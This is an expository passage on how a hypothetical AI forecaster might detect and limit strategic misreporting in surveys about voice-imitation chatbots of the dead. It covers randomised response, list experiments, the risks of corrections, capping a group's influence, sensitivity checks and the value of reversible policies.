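Privacy removes respondents' fear of exposure, but they may still want to steer the AI, and privacy can make that easier. A supporter who says yes to a direct question can do nothing more to raise the result. Under randomised response, an honest supporter says yes only three quarters of the time, so one who says yes whatever the wheel shows counts as one and a half supporters. If 10% of respondents do this, measured approval rises from 40% to 45%, and the wheel hides what they have done. Likewise, in the list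 experiment, a supporter who agrees with two of the four ordinary statements should answer 3, but can answer 5 and count as three supporters.

The forecaster should therefore ask for private answers in both groups of the first test. Among people whose answers don't count, a difference between private and direct answers would suggest that some are hiding their views out of fear or embarrassment. If the gap between the two groups remains when answers are private, fear is not the reason for it. Hidden approval also matters for the forecast, because a congregation where many people privately approve could change its public position quickly once a few speak up.

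### How a correction can do harm

Strong answers are often sincere, so it is risky for a forecaster to give them less weight when it finds signs of exaggeration. Elías, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, asked 2,666 Americans whether kidney donors should receive payment. Many supported or opposed payment however many extra transplants it would produce, and only about 18% would switch to supporting it if the increase were large enough. Respondents' choices about donating real money to a foundation that supports compensating donors were consistent with their survey answers. A forecaster that assumed reasonable people always change their answers when the consequences change would have wrongly concluded that many of these respondents were misreporting their views.

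Suppose the AI surveys 100 people about the chatbots and moves every rating 40% closer to 5, so that 10 counts as 8 and 0 counts as 2. Ten founders think the right rating is 6 but report 10, ten enthusiasts sincerely report 10, twenty believers sincerely report 0, and sixty people report 5. Honest reports would average 4.6, but the founders' lies raise the average to 5. The correction lowers the ratings at the top by 40 points in total and raises those at the bottom by the same amount. The average is therefore still 5, and the correction has distorted the ratings of thirty sincere people without reducing the effect of the lies.

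It also gives honest people a reason to exaggerate. An honest answer of 8 now counts as 6.8, so someone who wants it to count as 8 has to report 10. Someone whose honest answer is 10 can never make it count as more than 8.

Correcting only the founders' answers would work better in this example, but the AI would have to know who the founders are and what they believe. Morgan and Stocken's corrections for strategic answers depend on similar knowledge. Contacting the people named on submissions can expose forgeries, but not whether a real person believes what they wrote. A correction based on group membership also affects honest members, such as a company engineer who thinks 3 is right and says so.

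Whoever chooses the correction can influence the result. In the first test, designers who favour loose limits could attribute the 0.6 gap to careful thought and use 5.6, while those who favour strict limits could attribute it to steering and use 5.0. Designers of either kind could also keep comparing subgroups until one looked suspicious. With twenty independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one will look suspicious is 64% even if everybody is honest.

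Designers can reduce this discretion by publishing their tests and corrections before collecting any answers. They can also have an analyst apply them without knowing which end of the scale stands for a ban, so the analyst can't favour one side. The AI should publish the forecast both with and without the correction, so people can see how much it depends on the designers' judgment.

### Limiting the damage from lies nobody finds

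Some misreports will pass every test, so a designer should also limit their effect, for example by capping each group's influence. If a group's reports make up at most 5% of the weight in an average, the group can't move that average by more than half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, even if all its members switch from 0 to 10. If their true rating is 6 and they report 10, they move it by at most 0.2.

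A flat cap is unfair to large groups. If believers make up 20% of the population, giving them 5% of the weight leaves them with a quarter of their proportional influence. It is fairer to cap each group's weight at its share of the population. In the earlier online consultation, satisfied customers raised the average from 5 to 7. If customers make up 1% of adults, giving them 1% of the weight brings the average back to 5.03. But this works only if the forecaster can tell who is a customer, and a company could ask its customers not to mention that they are.

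The AI should also check whether its decision would stay the same if a plausible number of reports were false. Frank, Lin and colleagues (2023) review ways to calculate how wrong the evidence would have to be to change a conclusion, including how many cases one would have to replace. Suppose the AI will loosen the limits only if the average of 1,000 ratings is above 5, and the average is 5.6. The ratings add up to 600 points more than the threshold requires. It would take 150 liars to account for that surplus if each reports 10 but believes the right rating is 6, or 60 liars if each believes it is 0.

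Whether 60 or 150 liars are plausible depends on the earlier tests and on who took part. In a random sample with few company employees, 60 may be hard to believe, but that many would be easy to arrange in an open consultation. If the average were 5.1, between 10 and 25 liars would be enough, and the AI should probably look for better evidence before acting. It can also repeat the calculation without the group that has the most at stake, or with the survey from before the announcement. If the decision changes each time, the AI shouldn't treat the public's answer as clear.

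When the evidence remains doubtful, the AI can choose an action it can later undo. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the right level is 6 and a 20% chance that it is 3 but false reports have hidden this. Suppose also that the harm in each year is the square of the distance from the right level, and that the truth will become clear after two years.

| Action | Expected harm over 20 years |
|---|---|
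| Set the level at 6 permanently | 36 |
| Set it at 4 for two years, then correct it | 6.8 |
| Set it at 6 for two years, then correct it | 3.6 |

In this example, nearly all the benefit comes from being able to correct the level. The cautious first step does slightly worse than going straight to 6, but it would do better if mistakes at high levels did more harm than mistakes at low ones, or if a large step were harder to undo.

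Both strict and loose policies can be hard to reverse. If a ban required companies to delete the recordings they hold, a widow could lose the only copies of her husband's voice, and loosening the policy later would not bring them back. The government could instead order companies to stop selling the chatbots but keep the recordings safe. Under a loose policy, a widow who has talked to the imitation every evening for two years may experience its removal as a second bereavement. The AI should therefore decide before a trial begins what will happen to participants if the trial ends. It could, for instance, let existing users continue while companies take no new ones.

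Two years of sales would also give the companies more money for the next campaign and more customers who want the chatbots to stay. A licence that lapses unless the government renews it would at least require the companies to make their case again. The government should base renewal on evidence the companies don't control, such as interviews with a random sample of users and their families.
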